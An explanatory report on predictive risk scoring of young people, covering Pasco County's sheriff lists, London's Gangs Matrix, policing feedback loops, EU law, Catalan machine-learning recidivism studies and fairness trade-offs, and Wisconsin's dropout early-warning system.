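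Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County in 2011 with a plan to stop crimes before they happened. His office later kept two lists, one of pupils who might become criminals and one of "prolific offenders".

The Tampa Bay Times revealed in November 2020 that analysts built the pupil list from three sources. The school district supplied grades, attendance and discipline records. The state's child-welfare database supplied histories of abuse and neglect. The sheriff's own files recorded which children had run away, broken the county's youth curfew, been the subject of a custody dispute or been caught with drugs, and who their friends were.

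A computer system rated each child in 16 categories as on track, at risk, off track or critical. A single D on a report card or three absences in a quarter was enough for an "at risk" label. Children also got that label if they had suffered abuse, seen violence at home or had a parent go to prison.

The list named 420 children, about 1.4% of the more than 30,000 pupils at the schools it covered. The sheriff's office did not tell the children or their parents. The schools superintendent and two high school principals said they had not known the office was using school data in this way.

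The sheriff's office said it used the list only to help deputies stationed in schools offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and clothes for children in need. It said the list also identified pupils at risk of truancy, self-harm or becoming victims of crime. But the office's manual mentioned none of those risks, and in five places it described finding children who were likely to become criminals. It also encouraged school deputies to use their relationships with pupils to look for "the seeds of criminal activity".

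To support the method, the office cited a 2015 study, which found that young people with several childhood traumas were more likely to become serious, violent offenders. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose own research the manual cites, called the link between trauma and crime "extremely weak" and expected that most of the flagged children would never get into serious trouble. His expectation is reasonable even if the link is strong, because few pupils become serious offenders. If 1% of pupils become serious offenders and a listed pupil is five times as likely to do so as the average pupil, then 21 of the 420 listed children (5%) will become serious offenders and 399 will not.

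### The "prolific offender" list

The second list relied on police records. In *Targeted*, an investigation for the same newspaper, McGrory and Bedi (2020) found that a computer scored people every three months and analysts then chose about 100 of them by hand. People got points for every arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. The score also rose if someone missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Juvenile records counted the same as adult ones.

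Nearly 1,000 people appeared on the list over five years, and at least one in ten was under 18. Twenty were 15 or younger when the reporters obtained the list. Some of the young people on it had only one or two arrests.

Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on listed people between September 2015 and 2020. They went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about five months, although his only arrest had been almost a year earlier and a probation officer was already checking on him. Former deputies said they were ordered to harass people on the list. If a family would not cooperate, deputies looked for minor violations such as long grass or missing house numbers. One mother was fined $2,500 for keeping five chickens.

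Three of the former officers were suing the sheriff, who dismissed them as disgruntled, but body-camera footage and internal emails support much of what they said. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes a deputy who wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". Wilson was writing for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented families in a lawsuit against the sheriff. Three parents, however, told McGrory and Bedi that the visits were welcome or did not bother them.

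It was easier to get onto the list than off it. One young woman had 14 arrests before she turned 17, went to prison and had no new arrest in the nine months after her release. Deputies still came to her door on New Year's Day and said they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years". The sheriff's office replied that she had faced 55 charges and that it reviewed the list every quarter. But most reoffending happens soon after an arrest, so nine months without a new arrest was substantial evidence that her risk had fallen.

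The sheriff's main defence was that crime had fallen. The Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation* reproduces the office's claim that property crime fell 35.6% between 2011 and 2019, and that residential burglaries fell 74.4%. But property crime fell at similar rates across the area's eight largest police jurisdictions, including Pasco. Violent crime per resident rose 8% in Pasco but fell 14% to 55% in the other seven.

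The office replied that its neighbors also used intelligence-led policing. Four neighboring agencies told the newspaper they did not use algorithms to choose priority offenders, while a fifth said it identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them. This kind of comparison can't rule out a small benefit, but it gives no reason to think the list caused the fall.

The sheriff also argued that the score avoided bias because it looked only at criminal history. McGrory and Bedi found no sign that the program singled people out by race in this mostly white county. But a score that ignores race can still be biased if police are more likely to arrest some people than others for the same behavior.

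Families sued, and the case settled on the eve of trial in December 2024. The sheriff admitted that the checks had violated the Constitution by going beyond any visitor's right to knock on a door, interfering with family relationships and denying people due process. He promised never to resume the program. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the office had begun phasing it out the year before the settlement. A sheriffs' insurance fund covered the $105,000 payment, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

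The settlement terms that Wilson describes concern the prolific-offender list, not the list of pupils. In April 2021, the US Department of Education began investigating the sharing of school data, according to The Oracle's *Pasco County schools must protect minors from profiling and privacy violations*. By then, the sheriff's office had started drafting a policy that put more weight on supporting pupils.

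### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix after riots in 2011 to list people likely to commit or suffer gang violence. Officers could add someone they had identified as a gang member if reliable intelligence from more than one source supported this. Each person's score reflected violence and weapons offences, along with intelligence about access to weapons or involvement in gang violence. Each person then got a red, amber or green grade, with green the lowest.

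The figures below come from MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022), by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime.

| October of | People listed | Under 18 | Average age | Graded green | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,331 | 18.8% | 20.8 | 53.5% | 78% |
| 2017 | 3,783 | 13.8% | 22.2 | 63.8% | 78% |
| 2021 | 2,012 | 7.7% | 23.3 | 65.4% | 80% |

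The number of under-18s on the list therefore fell from about 630 to about 150. Most people on the list were in its lowest band, and *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (Mayor of London, 2018) reports that 38% had a harm score of zero at any given time. People stayed on the list for more than two years on average.

Officers used the grades to decide whom to focus on, and they shared names with councils, probation, schools and health services. The police said this helped people leave gangs through mentoring, job support or a new home. Liberty, the human rights group that sued the force, wrote in *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) that data could also reach the immigration and welfare authorities, putting people at risk of losing their benefits or being deported.

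In 2018 Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated the Matrix. The ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* reports that the database had a valid purpose, but the police used it unlawfully because they did not properly separate victims from offenders and shared the data too widely. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people they had removed from the Matrix, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*.

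London police had better evidence for the Matrix than the Pasco sheriff had for the prolific-offender list. An analysis of more than 7,000 people on the Matrix found that their convictions, cautions and warnings rose before police listed them, dropped sharply once they were on the list and continued to fall, but more slowly, after they came off. They also became victims of crime less often. Gang violence was a serious problem in London, where police linked 81% of the people shot in 2021 to gangs.

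But police list people when their offending is at a peak, and it usually falls afterward whatever anyone does, as it did among the Vancouver teenagers on ordinary probation. Up to 43% of the people on the Matrix were also in custody, where they had less opportunity to offend. One of the claimants in Liberty's case reported that the Mayor's office said its researchers had allowed for the effects of growing up, but the claimant did not accept this. A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence unless it includes similar people whom police did not list.

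The other main dispute was about race. The 2018 review found that young Black men were overrepresented on the Matrix relative to their likelihood of committing gang violence or being victims of it. The later MOPAC analysis found that offending history was the strongest predictor of being listed and that ethnicity was a smaller but still significant one. Black males made up about 74% of suspects and victims in cases where police had recorded a threat to someone's life. That is closer to the Matrix's 80%, but there were few such cases.

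The Metropolitan Police reformed the Matrix but later abandoned it. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) reports that officers reviewed everyone graded green in 2019 and removed 488 people, and that the regulator said it was satisfied in February 2020. Liberty still sued, and in November 2022 the force admitted that the way it ran the Matrix was unlawful and had breached the right to a private and family life. It removed more than 1,100 people, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. The police stopped using the Matrix on February 13, 2024, and deleted the data a year later.

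The Violence Harm Assessment replaced the Matrix. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met to use Violence Harm Assessment to identify most harmful individuals*, it covers violence in general instead of gangs and scores offences by published measures of how much harm they do. It listed 1,413 people in March 2024. Ffrench and Whitfield, who campaigned against the Matrix, accept that the new tool is more systematic, limits how long people stay on it and does not share data with other agencies. They object that 67% of those listed are Black and that the police have not explained why.

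### How a list can seem to prove itself right

Both lists relied partly on records that police had produced, so extra police attention could make a group look more criminal. Suppose two groups of 1,000 teenagers offend at the same rate, and police list one group, perhaps because of a few early arrests. Officers then watch that group more closely and record more of its offenders.

| | Not listed | Listed |
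|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who offend | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Share of them whom police record | 20% | 60% |
| Recorded offenders | 60 (6%) | 180 (18%) |

The list predicts what the teenagers really did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. Validated against the records, its AUC is 0.64, about the same as some real juvenile risk tools. An analyst who uses the records to compare the two groups will find three times as many recorded offenders in the listed group and wrongly conclude that police chose well.

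Police create a feedback loop when they use the records to plan the next year. If they divide their attention in proportion to recorded offenders, the listed group gets three-quarters of it. That is the share it already had (60 points of detection out of 80), so the same figures repeat every year. If police had started with an even split, each group would have had a recorded rate of 12%, and that would have repeated too, so police can't tell from the records alone which split is fair.

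The loop also hides improvement, which is a particular problem with teenagers. Suppose offending falls from 30% to 20% in the listed group and stays at 30% in the other group. The records will show 12% of the listed group offending against 6% of the other group in the first year, and about 11% against 8% in the second. The records won't show the listed group offending less until the third year, when the figures are 9% and 10%. The delay would be longer if the list kept people on for years after their last offence.

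Pasco's rules could have created this kind of loop, because deputies fed what they learned on their checks back into the system, and a person's score rose with the number of police reports that named them. An arrest may also make a young person more likely to offend, which would strengthen the loop. In London, however, recorded offending fell after police added people to the Matrix. It should have risen if closer watching had been the main effect. Measuring how much the loop mattered in either place would require a survey of how much listed and unlisted people actually offended.

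### Two models of the loop

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, models the problem for neighborhoods with an urn that holds red balls for one neighborhood and blue balls for another. The balls stand for the crime records that a prediction program learns from. Each day police draw a ball at random, send their patrol to the matching neighborhood and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

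If one neighborhood has even slightly more crime, the urn slowly fills with its color until nearly every patrol goes there. A neighborhood with 52% of the crime eventually gets almost all the patrols, when it should get about 52%. If the two crime rates are equal, the split settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on chance early on.

The model assumes that crime rates stay constant, that patrols do not prevent crime and that police find crime only where they go. In reality, patrols can deter crime, and victims report many crimes. Ensign and colleagues found that adding crimes reported by residents weakens the runaway effect but does not remove it.

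They also proposed a correction that gives less weight to crimes found where police were likely to go anyway. If the patrol had a 75% chance of going to the red neighborhood, a crime found there adds a ball 25% of the time. A crime found in the blue neighborhood, where the patrol had a 25% chance of going, adds one 75% of the time. With equal crime rates, the two colors grow equally fast (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25 × 0.75). With unequal rates, the urn settles at the true proportions of crime in the two neighborhoods.

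*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, covers any model whose use changes the data it is meant to predict. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the data shift only a little when the model changes and the measure of error is suitably smooth and bowl-shaped. A stable model is not necessarily a good one, since both the three-quarters split and the even split in the example above are stable. The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, but an arrest stays in a young person's file for years after the model that led to it has been replaced.

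Agencies could break the loop by using information that does not depend on where police look. This could come from surveying young people about their offending, relying more on crimes that victims report, or checking a small random sample of people who are not on the list. If agencies knew what share of offending their records captured, they could also correct the recorded rates. In the example, dividing 6% by 0.2 and 18% by 0.6 gives the true rate of 30% in both cases. Leaving out offences that officers found only because of a list check would also help.

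### The law on predicting crime

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law on predictive AI. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned the use of AI to assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. A system that listed pupils by their grades and family history, as Pasco's did, would come close to what the ban forbids, but a police force could argue that an analyst made the final decision. The Matrix used offence records and intelligence, so the ban probably would not have covered it. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people. A lawyer for the Pasco families called the sheriff's algorithm "a glorified Excel spreadsheet", and a simple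 points system like that might not count as AI.

Less extreme uses are "high-risk", meaning they are legal but come with duties. In policing, these include assessing someone's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim, when the assessment does not rely solely on profiling. In education, they include deciding admissions, evaluating learning and judging what level of education a pupil should get. The list does not name dropout prediction, but a dropout prediction system could count as high-risk if a school used it to steer a pupil's learning.

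Developers of high-risk systems must test their accuracy, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using one. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also reduce the risk of feedback loops. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

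The Act has few rules specifically about children. Developers of high-risk systems must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. The Act also bans most uses of emotion recognition in schools and AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities to distort a person's behavior, but neither ban is about forecasting.

Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, children should not be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. But recitals only guide interpretation, and Article 22, the binding rule on such decisions, does not mention children. The GDPR covers schools and clinics, while a separate directive covers police work. Its limits on automated decisions also apply only to fully automated ones, so they would not have helped anyone on the Pasco or London lists, which officers and analysts controlled.

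Neither place is subject to the AI Act. The families in Pasco relied on the US Constitution, and Liberty relied on human rights and equality law. The cases depended on what police did with the lists, and the courts did not have to decide whether the predictions were accurate.

### Britain's plans to identify children earlier

The British government is considering prediction again. The Ministry of Justice's *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives* (2026), a policy paper on reforming youth justice in England and Wales, says ministers will ask an advisory panel about the potential role of "preventative analytics" in identifying children earlier. The government that published the paper in May has since left office, but the consultation it promised on childhood criminal records went ahead in November.

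The paper supports early intervention by citing the figure that about 80% of prolific adult offenders began offending as children. Because that figure comes from looking back at adults, it does not show how many children who offend will become prolific adult offenders. Even among the serious male offenders in the Pathways study, fewer than one in ten kept offending at a high rate.

The paper also contains a firmer plan to identify children who have a parent in prison, so that services can offer them support. Pasco's analysts used the same fact to mark a child as at risk of becoming a criminal. A false alarm does much less harm under the British plan, because a child who was never going to offend gets help that may be useful anyway. It would do more harm if the police could see the information, so the government will have to decide who gets access to it before deciding how to analyze it.

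## Machine learning on juvenile records in Catalonia

The police lists in Pasco County and London relied on points that people had chosen. A machine-learning model learns its weights from past cases, so it might find patterns that a points system misses. Researchers in Spain tested this in Catalonia, where the justice department publishes records on thousands of young offenders, some of whom also had a SAVRY assessment.

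### Learned models against the SAVRY

Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019), in *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, started with the 4,753 people who had offended between the ages of 12 and 17 and finished a juvenile sentence in Catalonia in 2010. Assessors had completed a SAVRY for 855 of them near the end of their sentences, mostly those with a higher risk of violence. By the end of 2015, 321 of the 855 (38%) had reoffended.

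The researchers trained seven algorithms, from logistic regression to a small neural network, on three sets of inputs. The first was what the justice system already had on file, such as age, sex, nationality, earlier offences and type of sentence. The second was the SAVRY ratings, including the assessor's final judgment, and the third combined the two. The researchers tested the models by cross-validation, splitting the group into ten parts, training on nine and predicting the tenth, then repeating until every person had a prediction from a model that was not trained on their case.

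| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| SAVRY total | 0.64 |
| Assessor's final rating | 0.66 |
| Best model, SAVRY ratings only | 0.66 |
| Best model, file records only | 0.70 |
| Best model, both | 0.71 |

With 855 people, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the gain over the SAVRY total is probably real but its size is uncertain. The comparison also favors the models because they were trained to predict any new offence, the outcome tested, while the SAVRY is designed for violence. Logistic regression did as well as the neural network, so the gain came mostly from fitting weights to local data and using more of the file, not from a complex algorithm.

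The best argument for the learned models is that they take less work. A model using only file records did better than assessors who had interviewed the teenagers and rated 24 items. But the assessors' judgment still added information. In a logistic regression that used all the inputs, nine of the ten strongest predictors were static facts such as sex, origin and age at the offence. The only SAVRY input among them was the assessor's final rating, which suggests that assessors noticed something the file did not contain.

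Cross-validation tests a model on people it was not trained on, but everyone in this study finished their sentence in the same year. The year of the offence was among the strongest predictors, with categories such as "2007 or 2008" that would not apply to anyone finishing a short sentence in 2016. The test therefore cannot detect cohort bias, which made the Chicago models overpredict.

### Newer studies

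*Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui, 2026) found five studies that combined machine learning with a structured juvenile risk tool or compared the two. The Catalan figure in the table comes from a follow-up to the 2019 study.

| Place | Young people | Learned model's AUC | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State | 227,451 | 0.72 | logistic regression, 0.71 |
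| Florida | 11,472 | 0.74 | logistic regression, 0.74 |
| Singapore | 3,744 | 0.69 | logistic regression, 0.64 |
| Japan | 5,942 | 0.75 | the tool's own score, 0.67 |
| Catalonia | 855 | 0.73 | SAVRY total, 0.64 |

The gains from machine learning are largest when it is compared with a checklist's own score. Compared with logistic regression, the more complex models gained nothing in Florida, almost nothing in Washington and 0.05 in Singapore. Even with 227,451 cases, the AUC did not rise above 0.72, which suggests that the information in the records limits prediction. Similarly, *Predicting Juvenile Delinquency and Criminal Behavior in Adulthood Using Machine Learning*, a registered report using a national American survey, found that a regression that shrinks its weights predicted offending better than a more flexible method based on decision trees.

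According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), machine learning can do far better than older methods if the relations between inputs and outcome are complex, and about the same if they are simple. *Man and machine* (2026) adds that the largest gains come with data such as audio, video and text, and that advanced machine learning still seems to be rarely used in practice to assess crime risk.

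The review reports no test on a later cohort for any of the five studies, and it calls for checks of calibration and of stability over time. The AUCs in the table are therefore probably a little higher than an agency would get.

Other researchers predict a young person's first contact with the justice system. BOCSAR, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales in Australia, linked government records on a birth cohort and built a separate model for each age from birth to 17. The models flagged 1 to 2% of the cohort as likely to have contact before 18, and between 32% and 55% of those flags were correct, depending on the age at prediction. That is a good result for a fairly rare outcome, but at most ages a large share of the flagged children had no contact before 18.

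### Who got the false alarms

Tolan and colleagues also compared false positive rates, meaning the share of non-reoffenders whom a method wrongly flagged. The learned models' rate was almost twice as high for foreign teenagers as for Spanish ones. The SAVRY total's rates for the two groups were much closer, although it performed worse for teenagers of North African (Maghrebi) origin.

Recorded reoffending was 32% for Spanish teenagers, 46% for foreign ones and 55% for the Maghrebi subgroup, and 40% for boys against 20% for girls. The models learned these differences. Leaving nationality out of the inputs would not have solved the problem, because other inputs are related to it. Models trained only on the SAVRY ratings, which do not include nationality, still produced too many false alarms for Maghrebi teenagers.

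### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Some of this gap follows mathematically from the groups' different base rates. Suppose a tool gives every teenager a risk of either 20% or 60% and is perfectly calibrated for both Spanish and foreign teenagers. Each group's average score must then equal its base rate. The base rate is 32% for Spanish teenagers and 46% for foreign teenagers, so 30% of the Spanish group and 65% of the foreign group must get the high score.

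| Per 1,000 teenagers | Spanish | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 320 | 460 |
| Flagged (60% risk) | 300 | 650 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 180 | 390 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 120 | 260 |
| False positive rate | 120 of 680 (18%) | 260 of 540 (48%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 140 of 320 (44%) | 70 of 460 (15%) |

The tool ranks teenagers by risk about equally well in both groups, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.68, and 60% of those it flags in each group reoffend. But among teenagers who do not reoffend, foreigners are 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as the others.

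A court could lower the false positive rate for foreign teenagers to 18% by removing the high-risk flag from some of them. But it cannot tell which of them will reoffend, so it would have to choose at random. About 42% of the foreign teenagers labeled "low risk" would then reoffend, compared with 20% of the Spanish ones.

The general rule follows from the definition of PPV:

false positive rate = sens × (1 − PPV)/PPV × base/(1 − base)

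If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same PPV, their false positive rates are proportional to their odds of reoffending, base rate/(1 − base rate). In Catalonia, these odds are 0.47 for Spanish teenagers and 0.86 for foreign teenagers, a ratio of 1.8. Base rates alone could therefore produce a gap close to the one Tolan and colleagues found.

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates is narrower than people often assume, according to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023). A calibrated score can have the same AUC in both groups, and decisions based on it can sometimes have equal error rates too. A court might equalize error rates by setting a higher cut-off for foreigners, but it would then treat two teenagers with the same risk differently because of their nationality. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect,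 the two groups' calibrated scores cannot have the same distribution both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders.

The SAVRY total probably had the opposite fault, in that the same score went with more reoffending among foreign teenagers than among Spanish ones. Foreign teenagers scored only one point higher on average, which by a rough calculation means one to two percentage points of extra risk, but their recorded reoffending rate was 14 percentage points higher.

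Which fault is worse depends partly on why the base rates differ. The outcome was rearrest, and Tolan and colleagues warn that stricter policing of a minority could have inflated its rate. Arrest records alone can't show whether the gap comes from policing or behavior. If policing explains all of it, the learned models were predicting police attention, and SAVRY scores matched the teenagers' behavior more closely. If the gap comes from behavior, the SAVRY understated the risk for foreigners.

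### What correcting the gap cost

In *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism*, Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020) changed the training data in two ways to look for the causes of bias. They first added extra copies of some cases until both groups had the same reoffending rate. This lowered AUC by only about 0.01 and narrowed the gaps between the groups, often to within the range the researchers treated as acceptable. Unequal reoffending rates were therefore an important cause of the bias, though not the only one.

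The second method transformed the data to remove anything that revealed a teenager's sex or nationality. This lowered the models' AUC by about 0.06 on average, to roughly the SAVRY's level. The models then relied more on dynamic factors, such as attitudes, family relations and interest in school.

The gap narrowed partly because the models made more mistakes about the group that had been better off. When the models had all the inputs, removing group information raised the false positive rate for Spanish teenagers without lowering it for foreign ones. Equalizing the rates for foreigners as a whole left Maghrebi teenagers with too many false positives. Some corrections for sex went too far and put girls at a disadvantage, probably because the sample included only 108 of them. Miron and colleagues used both methods to diagnose the problem and do not recommend either as a solution.

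### Groups too small to judge

Petersen and colleagues analyzed 4,652 cases from the same Catalan records, of which 34% involved reoffending within five years. They could include far more people because cases did not need a SAVRY assessment. They trained a model on 70% of the cases, calibrated it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%, about 930. The model's AUC was above 0.7. They also checked the model on 41 groups defined by sex, age, origin, province or combinations of these, each with at least 100 people in the test set.

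The estimates for small groups were so uncertain that the researchers called reliable statements about fairness "near-impossible". In a group of 100 with 34 reoffenders, a measured AUC of 0.70 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.81, and a measured false positive rate of 30% is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 41%. Estimating the false positive rate to within five points either way would take about 490 people from the group in the test set, more than half of everyone tested.

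Some common measures of calibration error also give higher values for smaller groups, even when the predictions are equally good. Petersen and colleagues propose a measure that reduces this bias. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) offers a framework for testing whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would explain, and applies it to models of reoffending by adult prisoners.

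The same caution applies to the 2019 results. Their error bars reflect only how much the results changed when the researchers reshuffled the data, not the chance that the sample was unusual. The gap between foreign and Spanish teenagers is still probably real, because it is based on 178 foreign and 356 Spanish non-reoffenders. The figures for Maghrebi teenagers are less certain because they are based on only 57 non-reoffenders.

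### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if a model passes every test of fairness between groups, an equally accurate model may give the same person a different prediction. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how often this happens with RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used for adults since 2009.

The researchers built a dataset of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and tested their models on people released in 2019, later than anyone in the training data. Reoffending meant returning to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. The models were simple scoring systems with whole-number weights, and they did about as well as a more complex method based on decision trees.

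Singh and Castillo collected 78 models of similar accuracy. Two models picked at random made the same prediction about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models disagreed about the remaining 30% or so, so whether those people counted as likely to reoffend depended on which model the prison chose. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

The researchers suggest giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, this would have produced about 200 fewer false alarms than a typical single model but missed about 77 more reoffenders. Part of the benefit came from correcting the models' tendency to overpredict reoffending. About 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, partly because the researchers could not yet confirm which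 recently released people had stayed out of prison. Only 29% of the 2019 group reoffended.

The same problem should arise with minors. Juvenile models also rank people only moderately well, so many teenagers will be close to any cut-off. Juvenile datasets are often smaller too, which makes a model's weights less certain and could increase disagreement. The 30% figure does not apply to minors, because adults returning to prison differ from teenagers being rearrested. Singh and Castillo also required that a worse rating on any factor never lower a person's score, and they selected models with small gaps between groups. Both conditions may have reduced disagreement.

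The lowest-score rule suits minors when a high score leads to detention or closer supervision, because a false alarm harms the teenager. It suits them less when scores are used to assign mentors or places in treatment programs, because it would turn away teenagers whom most of the models had identified as needing help.

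## Dropout prediction in Wisconsin schools

Between 2012 and 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, the state's education agency, used a machine-learning system to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. A high risk score in a school is supposed to lead to tutoring or counseling, so a false alarm ought to do less harm than in juvenile justice, where a high score can lead to custody. Researchers have since tested how accurate the Wisconsin scores were and whether using them helped pupils graduate.

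### Scores, colors and instructions

According to the news site The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), the state's education department asked in 2011 for $20 million to give directly to struggling districts. Then-governor Scott Walker instead cut nearly $800 million from state school funding over two years. In 2012 the department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), hoping to narrow some of the widest racial gaps in the country. In 2022, 94% of White pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic pupils and 71% of Black pupils.

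For each pupil in grades six to nine (roughly ages 11 to 15), DEWS used the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test scores. It also used race, sex, disability, English skills and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. Other inputs described the pupil's year group, including its average test scores and the share of pupils who were not White. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) counts more than 40 inputs.

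The department trained a new model for each grade every year, using the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. The software tried dozens of algorithms, including methods that combine many decision trees, and kept those that performed best. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so its newest data were five years old.

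The score, from 0 to 100, was the estimated percentage chance that a pupil would graduate within four years of starting high school. A pupil who needed a fifth year counted as a dropout. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide for school staff, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the department set a cut-off of 78.5 and gave each score a margin of error, usually about three points. If the whole range lay below 78.5, the pupil's name appeared in red, for high risk. If the whole range lay above it, the name appeared in green, for low risk. All other names appeared in yellow, for moderate risk. About 11% of pupils were red and 6% yellow.

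The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told schools to act immediately on pupils flagged red and to consider those flagged yellow afterward. Its leaflet *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* compares the red flag to a car's "check engine" light and advises staff to combine it with current grades and attendance. But schools got no set instructions on what help to give, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, and nobody systematically recorded the help they gave.

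### How accurate the scores were

The main evaluation, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025), used nearly a decade of the department's data. The detailed figures below come from a September 2023 revision of the paper.

Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 pupils with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of green pupils did, compared with 83% of yellow pupils and just under 70% of red pupils. By these figures, the red group included about half of all the pupils who did not graduate on time, and the red and yellow groups together included a little over 60%. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that the system's builder had estimated in 2015 but higher than that of most juvenile risk tools.

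DEWS ranked pupils well but consistently understated their chances of graduating, and the error was large at the low end of the scale. White pupils with a score of about 35 graduated roughly 80% of the time. The department told staff that a pupil with a score of 60 resembled earlier pupils who had graduated 60% of the time, so a teacher who took a low score literally would have been far too pessimistic.

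Change between generations cannot explain an error of that size. Pupils with a score of 35 graduated 80% of the time, so the score put their odds of graduating too low by a factor of about seven. A rise in the state's graduation rate from 85% to 90% would multiply the odds by only 1.6. Retraining the models every year was therefore not enough to keep them calibrated.

The Markup reported that when DEWS predicted a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar rate, but this figure makes DEWS sound worse than it was. DEWS labeled pupils red if their predicted chance of graduating on time was below about 75%, so a pupil with a 70% chance was correctly labeled red but would probably graduate. Pupils labeled red were still several times as likely as the average pupil not to graduate on time.

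The Markup also found that DEWS was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils, and that the department had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. Differences in base rates could produce much of this gap, as they did among teenagers in Catalonia. At the 2022 graduation rates, if a system had caught the same share of non-graduates in every group and its red labels had been right equally often for each group, it would still have wrongly flagged Black graduates at about six times the rate for White graduates.

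Perdomo and colleagues found a different racial problem. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils scored about 35 and non-White pupils about 60. Both scores are labelled red, so the label would not separate these pupils. But a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would reach the White pupils sooner, although the non-White pupils were at equal risk. DEWS could therefore put non-White pupils too far down the list for help, as well as wrongly flagging more of those who were going to graduate.

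### Whether a red label helped

Red pupils graduated less often than green ones because they were at higher risk to begin with, so a plain comparison can't show whether the label helped them. Perdomo and colleagues instead compared pupils just below and just above the cut-off for a red label, a method called a regression discontinuity design. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 got a red label and one at 78.6 got a yellow label, though the two were almost identical. If schools gave red pupils more help and the help worked, the graduation rate should be higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

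The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They checked that pupils just above and just below it had similar attendance and backgrounds, and that scores did not bunch on one side. They included only districts that logged on to see the scores at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total. The table shows the results, including those for narrower and wider ranges of scores around the cut-off.

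| Labels compared | Distance from cut-off | Pupils | Gain in on-time graduation (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red instead of yellow | 0.5 points | 952 | 5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| Red instead of yellow | 1 point | 1,888 | 4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Red instead of yellow | 2 points | 3,461 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Yellow instead of green | 1 point | 2,746 | 2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

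The main estimate, a gain of 4.8 percentage points in graduation, would be a large benefit, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. If it held for every pupil labeled red, DEWS would have produced about 280 extra graduates a year. But the margin of error around every estimate includes zero, and the main estimate halves when the sample widens to pupils within two points of the cut-off. With fewer than 1,900 pupils near the cut-off, the study could reliably detect only a gain of about ten points or more, and few school programs raise graduation that much.

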